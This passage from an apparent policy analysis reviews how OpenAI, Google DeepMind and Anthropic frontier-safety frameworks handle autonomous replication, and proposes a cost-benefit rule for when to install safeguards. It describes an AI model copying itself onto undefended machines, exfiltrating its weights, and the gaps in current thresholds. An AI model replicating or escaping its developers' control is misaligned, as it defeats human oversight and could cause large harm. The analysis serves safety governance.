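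OpenAI does not currently track autonomous replication and adaptation as a category, but it still defines it as a potential source of severe harm. It lists making it a tracked category as the potential response, but says its account of the threat is not yet mature enough for that. The definition excludes replication that uses capabilities from the tracked categories, such as cybersecurity. An agent that spreads by breaking into servers might therefore come under the cybersecurity rules, where the relevant part of the "High" threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets". Palisade's targets had no defences, so an agent that spread only across machines like these could be covered by neither category.

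The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to show how it meets new laws, comes closer. It has three tiers for loss of control, and one example of the highest is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active countermeasures. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, and the highest tier describes a model better than the most expert humans at most complex projects. A model could sustain a population of copies on neglected machines long before it reached that level.

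AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists autonomy among the domains in Google DeepMind's first framework. The current version has no such domain, although it notes that measures against theft of the weights also protect against a model exfiltrating itself. Those measures, like OpenAI's isolation of its research systems, reduce the risk of replication even if nobody measures it. However, if a developer found that its model's success rate had risen from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 20, none of the three policies would require new safeguards on that ground alone.

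### Waiting for the margin to shrink

This all assumes that developers can reasonably hold back some safeguards while a model is far from the threshold. The reason to hold them back is that safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitors, and says its new security standards have caused great cost and delays to research. Google DeepMind treats proportionality as central to deciding whether a safeguard is sufficient, to balance safety with innovation. If every model needed the protections suited to the most dangerous one, developers would spend heavily on models that can't replicate, and might have less left for those that can.

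The case against using the estimate is that nobody can measure the margin well enough. Anthropic's first policy called for a "scaling buffer", meaning that the company should be able to scale up a model sixfold before it became dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one confidently. It relied on rough predictions instead. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and the judgment had become more subjective than it would like. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

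Both sides have a point, and which one should prevail depends on what the safeguard costs. Let q be the chance that a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready if the developer waits, H the expected harm in that case, and C the extra cost of starting now. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, the developer should start now when

q × H > C.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if it involves more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If H is set at $1 billion, a safeguard that costs $1 million to bring forward is worth it when q is above 0.1 per cent. No forecast of replication can distinguish 0.05 per cent from 0.5 per cent, so the developer should install cheap safeguards, such as automatic checks of network isolation, without consulting the margin. For a safeguard that costs $100 million, such as a long pause in training,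 the break-even point is 10 per cent. Step success rates from several models might well distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 30 per cent one, so the developer can use the margin to decide when to act.

This conclusion is sensitive to H, and the component tests provide evidence about q but almost none about H. If copies could persist against a serious effort to remove them, the harm might be far more than $1 billion. At $100 billion, even the expensive safeguard breaks even at 0.1 per cent, which is beyond the precision of any current estimate. The argument for waiting then fails for almost everything a developer could install. If most outbreaks would resemble a bad spam bot, H is much smaller and waiting is easier to defend.
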